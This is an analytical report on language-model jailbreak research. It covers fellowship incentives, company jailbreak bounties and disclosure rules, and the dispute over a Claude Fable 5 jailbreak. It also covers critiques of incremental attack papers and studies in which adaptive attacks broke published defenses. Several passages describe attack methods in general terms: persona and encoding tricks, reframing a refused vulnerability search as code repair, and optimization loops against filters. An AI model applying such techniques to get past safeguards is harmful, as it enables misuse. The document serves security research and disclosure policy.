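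MATS has published more data on its outcomes than most fellowships. In an alumni survey with a 46% response rate, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. The figure combines both answers, so it is hard to tell how many were confident. 30% of alumni also said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that determined might well have entered the field anyway, in which case MATS's good results partly reflect whom it selects. The program's leadership says a major funder has also evaluated MATS in detail, but the funder has not published the results.

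Many programs score their applicants and reject most of them, so they could study their own effects fairly cheaply by comparing people who just made the cutoff with people who just missed it. The two groups should be similar at the start, and later differences in their careers would be mostly due to the program. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Single cohorts are too small for it, so several programs would have to pool their data. The comparison would also reveal little about the very best applicants, who are far above the cutoff and who, some program staff believe, account for most of a program's impact.

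The same data could settle whether fellowships push newcomers toward attack papers. They do if people who narrowly got in later wrote a larger share of attack papers than people who narrowly missed. Judging by the project lists, the opposite result seems more likely, because rejected applicants would have had to find projects without a mentor and with less money.

### A system built for researchers

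A broader criticism is that the programs train too many researchers of any kind. Żurek finds that the field trains disproportionately few generalists, such as program managers, operations staff and people who build organizations. The organizers of a new program for generalists estimate that about seven non-research fellowships will produce around 300 graduates in 2026, compared with 2,000 or more from research fellowships. Generalist jobs often attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations.

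Żurek describes a self-sustaining pattern. A fellowship is the usual way to learn about the field and show commitment to its goals, but most fellowships select for research skill. A capable organizer may therefore have to become a passable researcher to get a first job. For such a person, a quick attack paper could be an attractive way into a program, since it requires little original theory and produces a result anyone can understand. This is a plausible source of incremental papers, but there is no evidence on how common it is.

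Recruiting researchers first can make sense because a technical person can learn to manage people on the job, by gradually taking on larger responsibilities, while a manager without technical training may take years to learn to judge which projects matter. This argument works for leading a research team but is much weaker for finance, events or communications, where a research paper is little evidence of how well someone would do the job.

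### What programs have tried

Extra time is the change that most directly affects project choice. MATS fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and in recent cohorts about 80% of applicants got one. In the large stream with mentors from several companies, fellows often receive further funding and finish their projects after the main program, usually with a paper as first or joint first author. This support makes it less risky to start a slow project. But fellows have to show strong research potential in the first three months to get an extension, so they still need early results.

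MATS also expanded in 2026, moving to three cohorts a year and adding tracks for biosecurity and for people who want to found organizations or build the field. The new tracks give some newcomers a way in that doesn't depend on technical research. The expansion added places but didn't give participants more time, since the autumn program lasted only ten weeks, at the short end of MATS's usual range. Constellation and Kairos, two organizations that support the field, planned a three-month residency for 15 to 30 generalists in summer 2026.

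Some of Teichman's interviewees wanted more radical changes. Employers complained that a three-month project is often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision, and they asked for longer periods of observation. Others suggested a four-week work trial designed only for hiring, which could screen four or five times as many people but would produce less research. They also wanted mentors to fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow's judgment, speed, communication and independence. Employers would then have less need to judge newcomers by their papers, so newcomers would have less reason to rush them out.

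## How AI companies' attention raises the value of attacks

A newcomer can also get noticed by breaking a company's model. AI companies pay for some jailbreaks, name the people who found them and invite applications for jobs working on safeguards. But they reserve most of the money for universal jailbreaks in a few dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons. A universal jailbreak is a method that gets a model to help with many harmful requests. The typical attack paper doesn't report one, so company rewards probably motivate few of the papers directly. They may matter more by giving researchers a reason to build a reputation for attacks.

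### What a successful attacker can win

Companies began paying for jailbreaks fairly recently. In August 2024, Axios reported in *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* that no tech company had a formal process for paying outside researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs. Anthropic, which already rewarded some invited researchers, was about to test a larger program that offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak and gave participants early access to unreleased safeguards.

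Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports two tests. In the first, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get a model guarded by filters to answer all ten forbidden questions, and none found one. The second was a public challenge that opened in February 2025, in which 339 people spent about 3,700 hours in a week on eight questions about chemical weapons. The filters held for five days, and then four participants got through all eight questions. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

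That is about $15 for each hour spent on the challenge, and 335 of the 339 participants won nothing. Anthropic announced the prizes two days after the challenge opened. Many participants must have had other reasons to take part, such as curiosity or reputation. Anthropic published the winners' names and ended its post by inviting readers to apply for research jobs on jailbreaks and other safeguards topics. It didn't report in the post whether it hired any of the winners.

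The most successful strategies in the challenge included encodings and role-play, both of which researchers had described by 2023. A company wants to know where its filter fails, and a known technique can show that as well as a new one. An attack can therefore be worth thousands of dollars to the company and still add little to the literature.

OpenAI runs similar programs for biology. OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got GPT-5 to answer ten questions, each in a new conversation, without setting off moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same sum for five questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) raised the reward to $50,000 and made the program ongoing, but kept it private. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement.

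An attack with a high success rate can easily fail a test like this. Suppose a prompt has an 80% chance of working on each question, independently of the others. The chance that it works on all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. At 85% per question, the chance rises to about 20%. A five-point gain that hardly matters in a paper could therefore nearly double the chance of winning. These numbers are only a rough guide, because real questions are related and attackers can revise their prompts, but small improvements do have practical value in this setting.

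The biggest prizes now go to attacks on agents. In October 2026 Gray Swan, a company that tests models for AI developers, launched an indirect prompt injection contest with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gray Swan also offers training certificates and may invite top performers to work on its testing projects. The best red-teamer on its original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne, so red-teamers don't need publications to succeed. But Gray Swan's chief executive says attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did, and fewer people can now do it.

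### Which jailbreaks companies ignore

Most jailbreaks earn no bounty. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety problems, such as hidden text that hijacks a user's agent at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). The program excludes jailbreaks, such as those that get a model to use rude language or return information easily found with a search engine. Anthropic's public bug bounty also excludes jailbreaks, though the company accepts reports of them by email. Google doesn't pay for them either, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

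The post adds that OpenAI's safety bounty had rewarded only six reports, and that its recent payments averaged $250, the minimum. Its author thinks the most likely reason is that OpenAI's systems are mostly robust, but also considers that few people may know about the program or that OpenAI may be reluctant to pay. OpenAI offers much more for conventional security flaws. In November 2026 it raised its maximum payout for one to $172,000, including bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

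These rules give some support to Van hamme's view in *Jailbreaking*, an undated post on a security company's site. He writes that "companies do not care about jailbreaking" and partly agrees with them. He argues that a serious attacker would rather download an open model and remove its refusals once than keep looking for prompts that work on a commercial one. He also thinks a jailbroken model reveals little that isn't already in textbooks or online, though he expects that to change as models improve.

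Van hamme's claim is roughly right about single bad answers, but it doesn't fit universal jailbreaks in dangerous subjects, for which OpenAI doubled its reward in 2026. The difference, according to Anthropic, is that a strategy that works across many queries poses the greatest risk of real-world harm. Someone planning a biological attack would need help with many steps, so one leaked answer would seldom be enough. Van hamme's point about open models also weakens as the gap between them and the best commercial models widens, because an attacker who wants the most capable model has to get past its safeguards.

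A paper that reports a five-point gain on a public list of requests would therefore be ineligible for nearly all of this money, but it could help its author get into a private program. For its May 2025 bounty, which paid up to $25,000, Anthropic (2025) invited applications from experienced red-teamers and people with "demonstrated expertise in identifying jailbreaks", and a published attack is an obvious way to demonstrate that. This benefit to authors is an inference from the entry rules, since no company has published how many of its participants had written attack papers.

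### Confidentiality and the decision to publish

The people best placed to find serious jailbreaks often can't publish them. In the AI Frontiers essay *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave describe from experience the rules that restrict publication. Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers and governments. Both would benefit from the changes they propose, but most of the rules they criticize are in the companies' own terms.

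By their account, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability-reporting programs. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. The two suggest that companies may stay silent because they fear creating a record that could later be used against them in court, but the two have no direct evidence of this.

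Companies also decide for themselves how serious a jailbreak is, usually by a rubric that outsiders can't see. One company may rate a jailbreak as critical while another would rate it as minor, and all of them have a reason to underrate severity, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. A participant whose submission is rejected may have no one to appeal to and still have to keep quiet about it.

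The NDAs have a sound purpose, because publishing a working jailbreak before a fix is ready would help criminals, but they last much longer than a fix should take. Anthropic's private program forbids participants from disclosing even fixed jailbreaks without permission. OpenAI's terms for GPT-5.5 cover all prompts, outputs, findings and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that it is unclear whether a participant may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

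A doctoral student who thinks she has found a universal jailbreak for biology questions may win $50,000 by entering a bounty with terms like these, but she then can't put the work in her thesis, whether she wins or not. If she stays out, she keeps the right to publish but may have no safe way to warn the company first. In Anthropic's case, she could write to the address in its policy, with no promise of payment, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave go too far there in saying that such a person has nowhere to go. She could avoid this problem by testing an ordinary attack on an open model with a public list of harmful requests.

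If many researchers reason this way, the most dangerous findings stay unpublished, which would make published attack research look more incremental than attack research as a whole. Outsiders can't check this, because the NDAs also hide how many findings there are. Some jailbreakers instead post their results on X, where they get public credit without peer review or a bounty.

### Evaluators who depend on access

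Organizations that test models before release get access that most researchers never have, and companies can withdraw it. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, said in the July 2026 Axios article *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks with a new model. Researchers often share a single connection with other testers and quickly hit its usage limit. Chan thinks these problems all arise because companies give access voluntarily.

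Gleave's experience at FAR.AI is similar. Companies listen to his team, but they dispute the severity of its findings, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee they will act. Evaluators who depend on companies for access have a reason for tact that a student with an open model doesn't have, so this dependence probably reduces the number of attack papers from professional testers. This evidence doesn't show that any evaluator has softened or withheld a result to keep its access.

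Despite this dependence, FAR.AI has published unflattering comparisons. In July 2026 it tested the safeguards of four leading models against requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 held, but those on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 cost less than $300 each to break. The two models whose safeguards held come from the two companies that pay for universal jailbreaks. The bounties may have helped, or these companies may care more about misuse and so spend more on both bounties and safeguards. Safeguards that hold in one test can still fail, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that a universal jailbreak has gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

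### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a report of a single jailbreak led to the shutdown of Claude Fable 5 for almost three weeks. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on June 9 along with Claude Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against use in cyberattacks, and Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected partners for defensive work.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed their report at Anthropic's request, describes the method in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave the model code with security flaws, some already public and some planted. The model refused to look for the flaws but agreed when the researchers described the task as ordinary repair work. A model has to find a flaw to repair it, so an attacker could look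 for weaknesses the same way. Kahn (2026) reports in *'Fix this code'* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the matter with the White House by phone.

On June 12 the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

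Nobody disputed that the model had refused one wording and accepted another, but they disagreed about what to call it. In its first statement, which Willison quotes, Anthropic called it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Moussouris denied that it bypassed the safeguards at all, because defenders find, fix and test flaws every day. The government considered it serious enough to restrict a commercial product on national security grounds.

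Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, a detail missing from Moussouris's account. Anthropic had eight other models, some of them much weaker, attempt the same demonstration, and all succeeded. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter that likewise called Fable 5's abilities far from unique, but Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read Amazon's report.

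This was a jailbreak under the usual definition, since a change of wording got help that the safeguards had blocked. It would count as a success in an attack paper, just as an answer about nerve gas would. But Anthropic had set its filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin, so someone could get past the filters and still be far from anything dangerous. A success rate doesn't measure how far into that margin an attack gets, which was the main thing the government needed to know in this case.

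Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Moussouris had predicted that the behavior could not meaningfully be fixed and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Only the second prediction was right, and in July she was still complaining of "trigger-happy guardrails".

The episode shows how much attention a very simple attack can attract, which might encourage others to look for more of them. But it is a poor guide to what an ordinary attack paper can achieve, because the finders worked for a company whose chief executive could call the White House, and politics may have played a part. CyberScoop quoted Senator Mark Warner, who pointed to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic and questioned whether national security was the real motive.

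Anthropic changed its rules for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It opened a separate reporting channel that pays nothing but requires no NDA. Researchers may publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same jailbreak to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that outside pressure led to the change. They welcome it but note that biological and chemical jailbreaks, which are no less dangerous, remain under the stricter rules.

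### Shared standards for severity and disclosure

After the dispute, Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, drafted a scale for cyber jailbreaks that runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four scores, which measure how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could obtain it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is rated 0 whatever its other scores. Otherwise, the sum of the four scores sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower.

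Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it then would have been serious, but would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. Amazon's finding would probably score 0 too if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right.

By this standard, most gains in attack success rate would hardly matter. Raising a known attack's success rate from 80% to 85% might make it slightly easier to use, but it wouldn't make the model's help more dangerous. Publishing a jailbreak that does offer dangerous help can raise its severity, because a technique gets the lowest score for availability if a trusted researcher keeps it confidential and the highest once it is public. An author could therefore make a finding look more serious by publishing it, even though the scale is meant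 to encourage careful disclosure.

A common scale leaves open who does the grading. Anthropic has a rule against lowering a score, but the rule gives little protection if Anthropic also chooses the four numbers that go into the score. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own rating system, which also considers capability gains, scope and ease of use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a standard that no single company controls, and a right of appeal to an independent expert.

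They also propose NDAs that keep prompts and harmful outputs secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They eventually want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them, warn every affected company at once and publicly credit the finder. Their model is the CERT Coordination Center, which has done this for software since 1988. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, had already called for a similar center, a standard report form and legal protection for researchers. They found that many researchers reported flaws to only one developer, or to none. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, an early tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT.

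Google objects that jailbreaks can't be patched like software bugs and need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defenses can block a whole class of attacks after seeing a few examples. The Fable 5 repair supports both sides, since it took about two weeks but made the model less useful for harmless coding. Transluce, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, offers a compromise in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. It gives developers advance notice of universal jailbreaks and other flaws that could soon cause concrete harm and have a feasible fix. It puts most other problems with a model's behavior in a separate category.

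A clearinghouse could bring some of the most important attacks into the open literature, because a researcher could report a dangerous jailbreak to it and still publish an account later. It would need strict acceptance criteria, because AI agents can already produce large numbers of variants of known attacks, and experts would have to grade any that it accepted.

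## What the papers contribute

A company can safely ignore a jailbreak that makes its model no more dangerous. Researchers usually publish such jailbreaks because others might still learn from them. Rando thinks most attack papers no longer teach researchers much. The evidence supports him on small variations of known attacks, but researchers have also produced some of the field's most useful results by using old techniques against defenses that people trusted.

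### Rando's argument

In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, Rando treats jailbreaks as a tool for evaluating refusal as a security feature. The early papers did this well by showing how fragile refusal was. He argues that jailbreaking has since become like ImageNet, an image-labeling contest in which teams competed for years to improve accuracy.

As evidence, he points out that researchers who test a model's robustness still use the original GCG and not its slightly improved successors. If the successors had revealed weaknesses that GCG misses, testers would have had a reason to switch. But a defense looks better against an older attack, so people who propose defenses have little reason to look for a newer one. The continued use of GCG shows that its successors had little influence, though they may have deserved more.

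In the full post, on ICLR Blogposts, Rando says what a jailbreak paper should do to earn a place at a main conference. It should expose a vulnerability in a model or defense that someone claims is robust, using requests that the model's own policy forbids. It should not iterate on a known vulnerability, for example with another fictional scenario or encoding. Slightly changing an attack to get past a patch meant to stop it doesn't count either, because everyone already knows that a patch leaves the underlying weakness in place. Rando also wants papers to explore the new threat models that arise as products change to include agents and models that take images as well as text.

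These criteria can conflict. For example, using an old technique to break a supposedly robust defense exposes a false claim but also iterates on a known vulnerability. Rando evidently accepts such work, because his example of a worthwhile target is Circuit Breakers, a well-known defense that trains a model to resist jailbreaks.

### The comparison with buffer overflows

Rando's model for the field is research on buffer overflows, in which an attacker sends a program more data than it has reserved memory for, and the excess overwrites important data. He writes that after an early paper explained the basic attack, academics didn't produce hundreds of papers on variants. The work that mattered either found fundamentally new ways to exploit the flaw or defended against it, for example by placing programs at unpredictable locations in memory.

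Return-oriented programming, one of the best-known later exploits, gets around a protection called W⊕X, under which a program can write to a region of memory or run code from it, but not both. Intel and AMD had changed their processors to support W⊕X, and Windows, Mac OS X and Linux had all adopted it. An attacker could still put code into memory but could no longer run it. Roemer and colleagues showed that an attacker can make a program do almost anything without adding code, by chaining together fragments of code already in memory.

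The same paper acknowledges that experts had known since the 1990s that W⊕X was not foolproof, and cites earlier attacks that reused existing code. The new attack still mattered because much of the computer industry relied on W⊕X, and the attack was a general way around it rather than one that worked on a single program. If an attack's importance depends on which beliefs it overturns rather than on how unfamiliar its parts are, GCG was important but most of its successors were not.

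The comparison with buffer overflows has limits. An overflow breaks a clear rule, that a program must not write outside its own memory, so defenders can say exactly what a protection prevents. Nobody has an equally clear rule for harmful text. People also kept finding overflows in individual programs long after researchers had turned to other problems, but they reported them to vendors and public databases instead of writing papers. People who find jailbreaks have had few places to report them, and some may write a paper because they have no better way to record a finding.

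### What Rando's colleagues replied

Some colleagues told Rando that incremental work is valuable because it brings people into the field and builds knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. He largely agrees, but thinks the same people could achieve more on problems that fewer researchers are exploring.

*Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (Carlini, 2020), a blog post by a researcher who has broken many published defenses, gives some evidence for the colleagues' view. He estimated that each of the main machine-learning conferences was receiving 50 to 100 papers on defenses against adversarial examples, with too few reviewers who knew how to check them. Some broken defenses got in because no expert happened to review them. Building an attack, even an unoriginal one, is practice in the skill the other reviewers lacked. This is a good reason to have students build attacks as exercises,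 but they can learn the skill without publishing the result.

Another reply was that nobody can reliably predict a paper's impact. GCG supports this, since it describes its difference from an older method as seemingly minor. Rando suggests discussing a project with outside colleagues while it is still an idea. Uncertainty is a reason to try many ideas, but researchers know much more about whether an idea was important once they have done the experiments.

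Others told Rando that the field may be making progress, because systems are getting harder to break in practice. He agrees that they are getting harder to break, but attributes this mostly to the complexity and secrecy of commercial systems, and notes that people have still broken all of them in some way. He discusses the disagreement at length in a paper with three colleagues, including Carlini.

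### Why progress is hard to measure

Rando and colleagues first published that paper in February 2025 as *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. By ICML 2026 they had given it a blunter title, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. They first warned that another decade of work "may fail" to produce meaningful progress, then changed this to "may be failing".

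Some researchers argue that problems in adversarial machine learning have become harder to define. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if a barely visible change makes the model mistake a cat for a dog. For a language model, someone has to decide what counts as harmful and what counts as an attack. A user who asks a model to repeat a harmful passage gets harmful text but reveals no vulnerability. Some attackers can now also retrain the model or remove parts of it. Researchers excluded such attackers when they studied image classifiers, because anyone who can retrain a classifier can easily make it fail.

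The problems are also harder to solve for language models than for image classifiers. Programs find stronger attacks on image classifiers than people can, but skilled people still find stronger attacks on language models than programs do, partly because no formula measures harm, so a program has no exact objective to optimize. Defenders therefore can't reliably generate the worst attacks and train against them, and they can't prove a limit on what an attacker could achieve.

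Evaluation has problems besides faulty scoring. A defense that filters a model's answers with the same judge that later scores the experiment will appear perfect, because it has already blocked every answer the judge would flag. Companies also update their models without saying so, which can prevent another team from repeating a test.

Rando and colleagues answer several opposing views. Some people argue that jailbreaks are an easier problem than adversarial images, because a model should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the context. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions, so it is hard even to define what it would mean for a model to never explain this. Others argue that companies can make failures rare enough by combining several safeguards. Rando and colleagues agree that this protects users, but warn that complex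 and secret systems prevent rigorous testing, which has led to serious breaches in other areas of security. Still others point out that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues reply that the average attack may fail more often while the best attack still works.

They say that researchers who can't solve a carefully limited problem have little hope of solving the general one. They don't directly answer the view that the field's problems look harder because it has finally moved from toy problems to real ones.

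Much of this dispute comes from using two standards of success. A company can reasonably call it progress if an attack that once took minutes now takes a day, but a scientist who wants to know whether anyone can make a model refuse reliably will see little progress, because the answer is still no. The paper gives at least two valid reasons for attack research, studying real-world vulnerabilities and advancing scientific understanding, and recommends that researchers state which one applies. A five-point gain on a small open model without filters usually serves neither purpose, because few people depend on that setup and the result doesn't explain why the model failed.

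### Attacks that corrected false claims

The best evidence for the value of attack papers comes from studies that broke published defenses. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defenses that had recently appeared at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. It chose defenses that illustrated different ideas and reported the results for all of them. Every defense was much weaker than its paper had claimed, and most were no more robust than an ordinary model.

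Such a mistake can happen with a defense called k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the k largest values in each layer of a network and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the input can change which values are kept, so the network's output can change abruptly. The gradient, the direction in which the model's error increases, is then no longer useful for finding inputs that fool the network. Attacks that follow it fail and the defense looks strong, even though such inputs may still exist.

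By Carlini's count, ten of the thirteen papers included an adaptive attack on their own defense. These attacks were too weak, and several merely reused one that had beaten an earlier defense. Tramèr and colleagues did better with existing techniques. Carlini was more worried that the defenses had failed in the same ways as earlier ones, and wrote that there was no "new deep lesson" in how they broke. He also pointed out that authors have little incentive to find the flaws in their own defense, because success would leave them with nothing to publish.

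Five years later, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) repeated the exercise for language models. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Each automated attack ran in a loop, proposing inputs, scoring how well they worked, and using the best to improve the next proposals. The team adapted this loop to each defense and also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers.

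| Defense | How it works | Result of an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Emphasize the user's real task in the prompt | Above 95% success, against as little as 1% for standard attacks |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by optimization | 98% success |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against known jailbreaks | 100% success |
| StruQ | Trains the model against known injections | Success in every case tested |
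| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against known injections | 96% success, against a reported 2% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter suspicious inputs | Above 90% success |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious inputs | 71% success |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a hidden test task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the model to detect an injection | 76% success, or 95% by an attacker who knew the method |

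The table overstates what an ordinary attacker could do. Nasr and colleagues used a lot of computing power, picked the attack they thought most likely to work on each defense, and gave their search access to each filter's confidence scores. They don't recommend abandoning filters, which still stop unsophisticated attackers. But the defense papers had claimed or implied that their methods would hold up, and these tests showed that they didn't. The team also checked the successful attacks by hand, so the results aren't due to a lenient judge.

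The techniques were again old. Nasr and colleagues write that existing ideas were enough when applied "adaptively and carefully". A reviewer who demanded a new kind of attack would have had grounds to reject both studies, although readers learned more about security from them than they do from most new attacks.

The two studies examined 25 defenses between them, so a field can get this benefit without hundreds of papers, but someone has to keep doing the work. By 2020, nearly all papers on defenses against adversarial examples included adaptive attacks. When researchers moved on to language models, most of them went back to testing defenses on fixed lists of old attacks, and Nasr and colleagues consider current practice worse than it was a decade earlier. The lesson from image classifiers had been in print the whole time, so publishing a correction is not enough to change how people test.

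### Old attacks as material for defenses

Incremental attack papers might still help by giving defenders more examples to train and test on, but the results of training on known attacks are discouraging. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign all trained models this way, and all failed against attacks adapted to them. Earlier, training image classifiers on a fixed set of altered images had also given little protection. Generating fresh attacks against the model throughout its training worked better, and for that purpose one good attack program is more useful than a large archive of attacks that once worked.

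Fixed lists are also poor tests, because developers can overfit to a public list. Nasr and colleagues found that defenses with near-zero attack success rates on such lists are often among the easiest to break with a new attack. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution by using existing attacks to build safety benchmarks that are easy to update. These benchmarks are harder to overfit to, but they still measure resistance to familiar kinds of attack, so a good score is only a minimum requirement.

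That minimum is worth checking because some leading models don't meet it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that a team including one of them combined simple, publicly available techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. A developer could have tried the same combinations before release. The techniques were useful here because someone collected and combined them, and it probably mattered little whether each one worked 60% or 65% of the time on its own.

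Researchers also use known attacks to study how models work. Ball and colleagues found evidence that effective jailbreaks make a model represent a request as less harmful. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, 2026) found that attacks that give the model a persona carry over to other models far more often than attacks that use ciphers. The proposed explanation is that persona attacks use ordinary language, which many models represent in similar ways, while a cipher depends on one model's quirks. Defenders can use this to guess which attacks on a competitor's model are likely to affect their own. Such studies need several kinds of attack, but a tenth persona attack would add little to them.

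### Whether systems are getting harder to break

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, provides direct evidence about commercial systems. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of its safeguards team, compares two models released six months apart. The team needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first and more than seven hours for the second, roughly a fortyfold increase. The team has nevertheless broken every model it has tried.

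The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that an already public attack broke the first model, while the second required a new one. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. Davies calls time a rough measure, and two tests are too few to show a trend. The institute describes the models only as leading systems, so some of the gap could reflect differences between companies. Davies's team also found that recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours to break.

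But the attackers were also improving. Davies says his team develops more sophisticated methods whenever defenders make progress. If the team had used only the skills it had six months earlier, it might have needed even longer with the second model.

Gains in robustness depend mainly on where companies choose to invest. Breaking one model's safeguards took about five hours for biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Smarter models are not much safer by default. In data from a public competition, scores on a science test explained less than 10% of the variation in robustness between models (R² = 0.097).

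It is hard to say how much attack papers contributed to this improvement. The UK AI Security Institute attributes it to better safety training, real-time monitoring, and more effort to find and fix universal jailbreaks. Finding jailbreaks is attack research, but much of it happens privately between testers and companies. Published papers probably helped with the easier task of defending against known attacks. Any competent developer can test for an attack once it is public, and the second model was not broken by a public attack.

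More recent results suggest a different bottleneck, which is getting developers to adopt defenses that already exist. In FAR.AI's July 2026 comparison of four models, testers found no universal jailbreak for two of them below an estimated cost of $14,000, while the other two were cheap to break. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* proposes a minimum standard consisting only of defenses that other developers already use. If the weaker models could catch up by adopting existing defenses, their developers don't need another attack paper to know what to do. An attack on the two stronger models would be more informative, but it is also much more expensive to find.

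### New attacks from old parts

*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (ICLR 2026) provides the most systematic evidence that attack papers repeat one another. It reduced about 17,000 skills from 32 attack papers to roughly 400. A skill is a single trick, such as adopting a persona or appealing to authority.

The team used language models to extract the skills from two years of papers. It then applied sparse dictionary learning, a method that describes many items as mixtures of a few basic ones. If x is a numerical description of a skill, the method looks for basic skills d₁, d₂, … and weights a₁, a₂, … such that

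x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₖdₖ,

with nearly all of the weights equal to zero. When the team used the dictionary to explain attacks that had played no part in building it, the explanations improved as the dictionary covered more skills.

The drop from 17,000 skills to 400 does not by itself show that the papers share tricks. The 17,000 amount to more than 500 per paper, and no paper contains 500 separate ideas, so many must be repetitions within a single paper. The final dictionary has about 12 basic skills per paper, so the numbers could have been much the same even if no two papers had a trick in common.

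The test on unseen attacks is better evidence, because it compares later work with earlier work. But describing a known attack as a combination of old tricks is easier than predicting which combination will work. The improvement with a larger dictionary is also partly built into the method, since adding basic skills can't make the best available description worse.

Recombination can also be a contribution, because a model that resists two tricks separately may fail when they are combined, and defenders want to know about those failures. With 400 basic skills, there are 79,800 possible pairs and more than 10 million possible sets of three, though most would be useless or make no sense. Researchers can search these combinations more efficiently with a program that tries thousands of them than by writing a paper on each.

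The team used its dictionary to train a model on many different combinations of basic skills instead of on complete attacks from the literature. The model became more resistant to attacks it had not seen, including ones spread over several turns of conversation, and still refused few harmless requests. Covering more kinds of skill helped more than adding data. So for a defender, a paper that adds one missing skill to the dictionary is more useful than several that rearrange the existing ones. The method still has to withstand the kind of adaptive attack that defeated Circuit Breakers before anyone should rely on it.

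### Which papers the evidence favors

Papers are easiest to justify when they test a claim people rely on, even if every technique in them is old. Such papers have repeatedly stopped researchers from trusting ineffective defenses that peer review had failed to catch. Much of this evidence comes from a small group of researchers who specialize in breaking defenses, especially Carlini and Tramèr. They also wrote some of the criticism of the field, but their results don't depend on their opinions. In 2020 they contacted the creators of all thirteen defenses they had attacked. One group never replied, and the rest acknowledged that the attacks worked.

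There is also good support for the value of papers that reveal a new skill or threat model, since defenders can't train for a trick nobody has described. Papers that use known attacks to explain why models fail are promising, although there is less evidence so far that their explanations lead to better defenses. Tools that combine known attacks automatically have already found serious weaknesses in leading products. All of this evidence concerns misuse, and we can learn little from it about how much the same work helps with misalignment.

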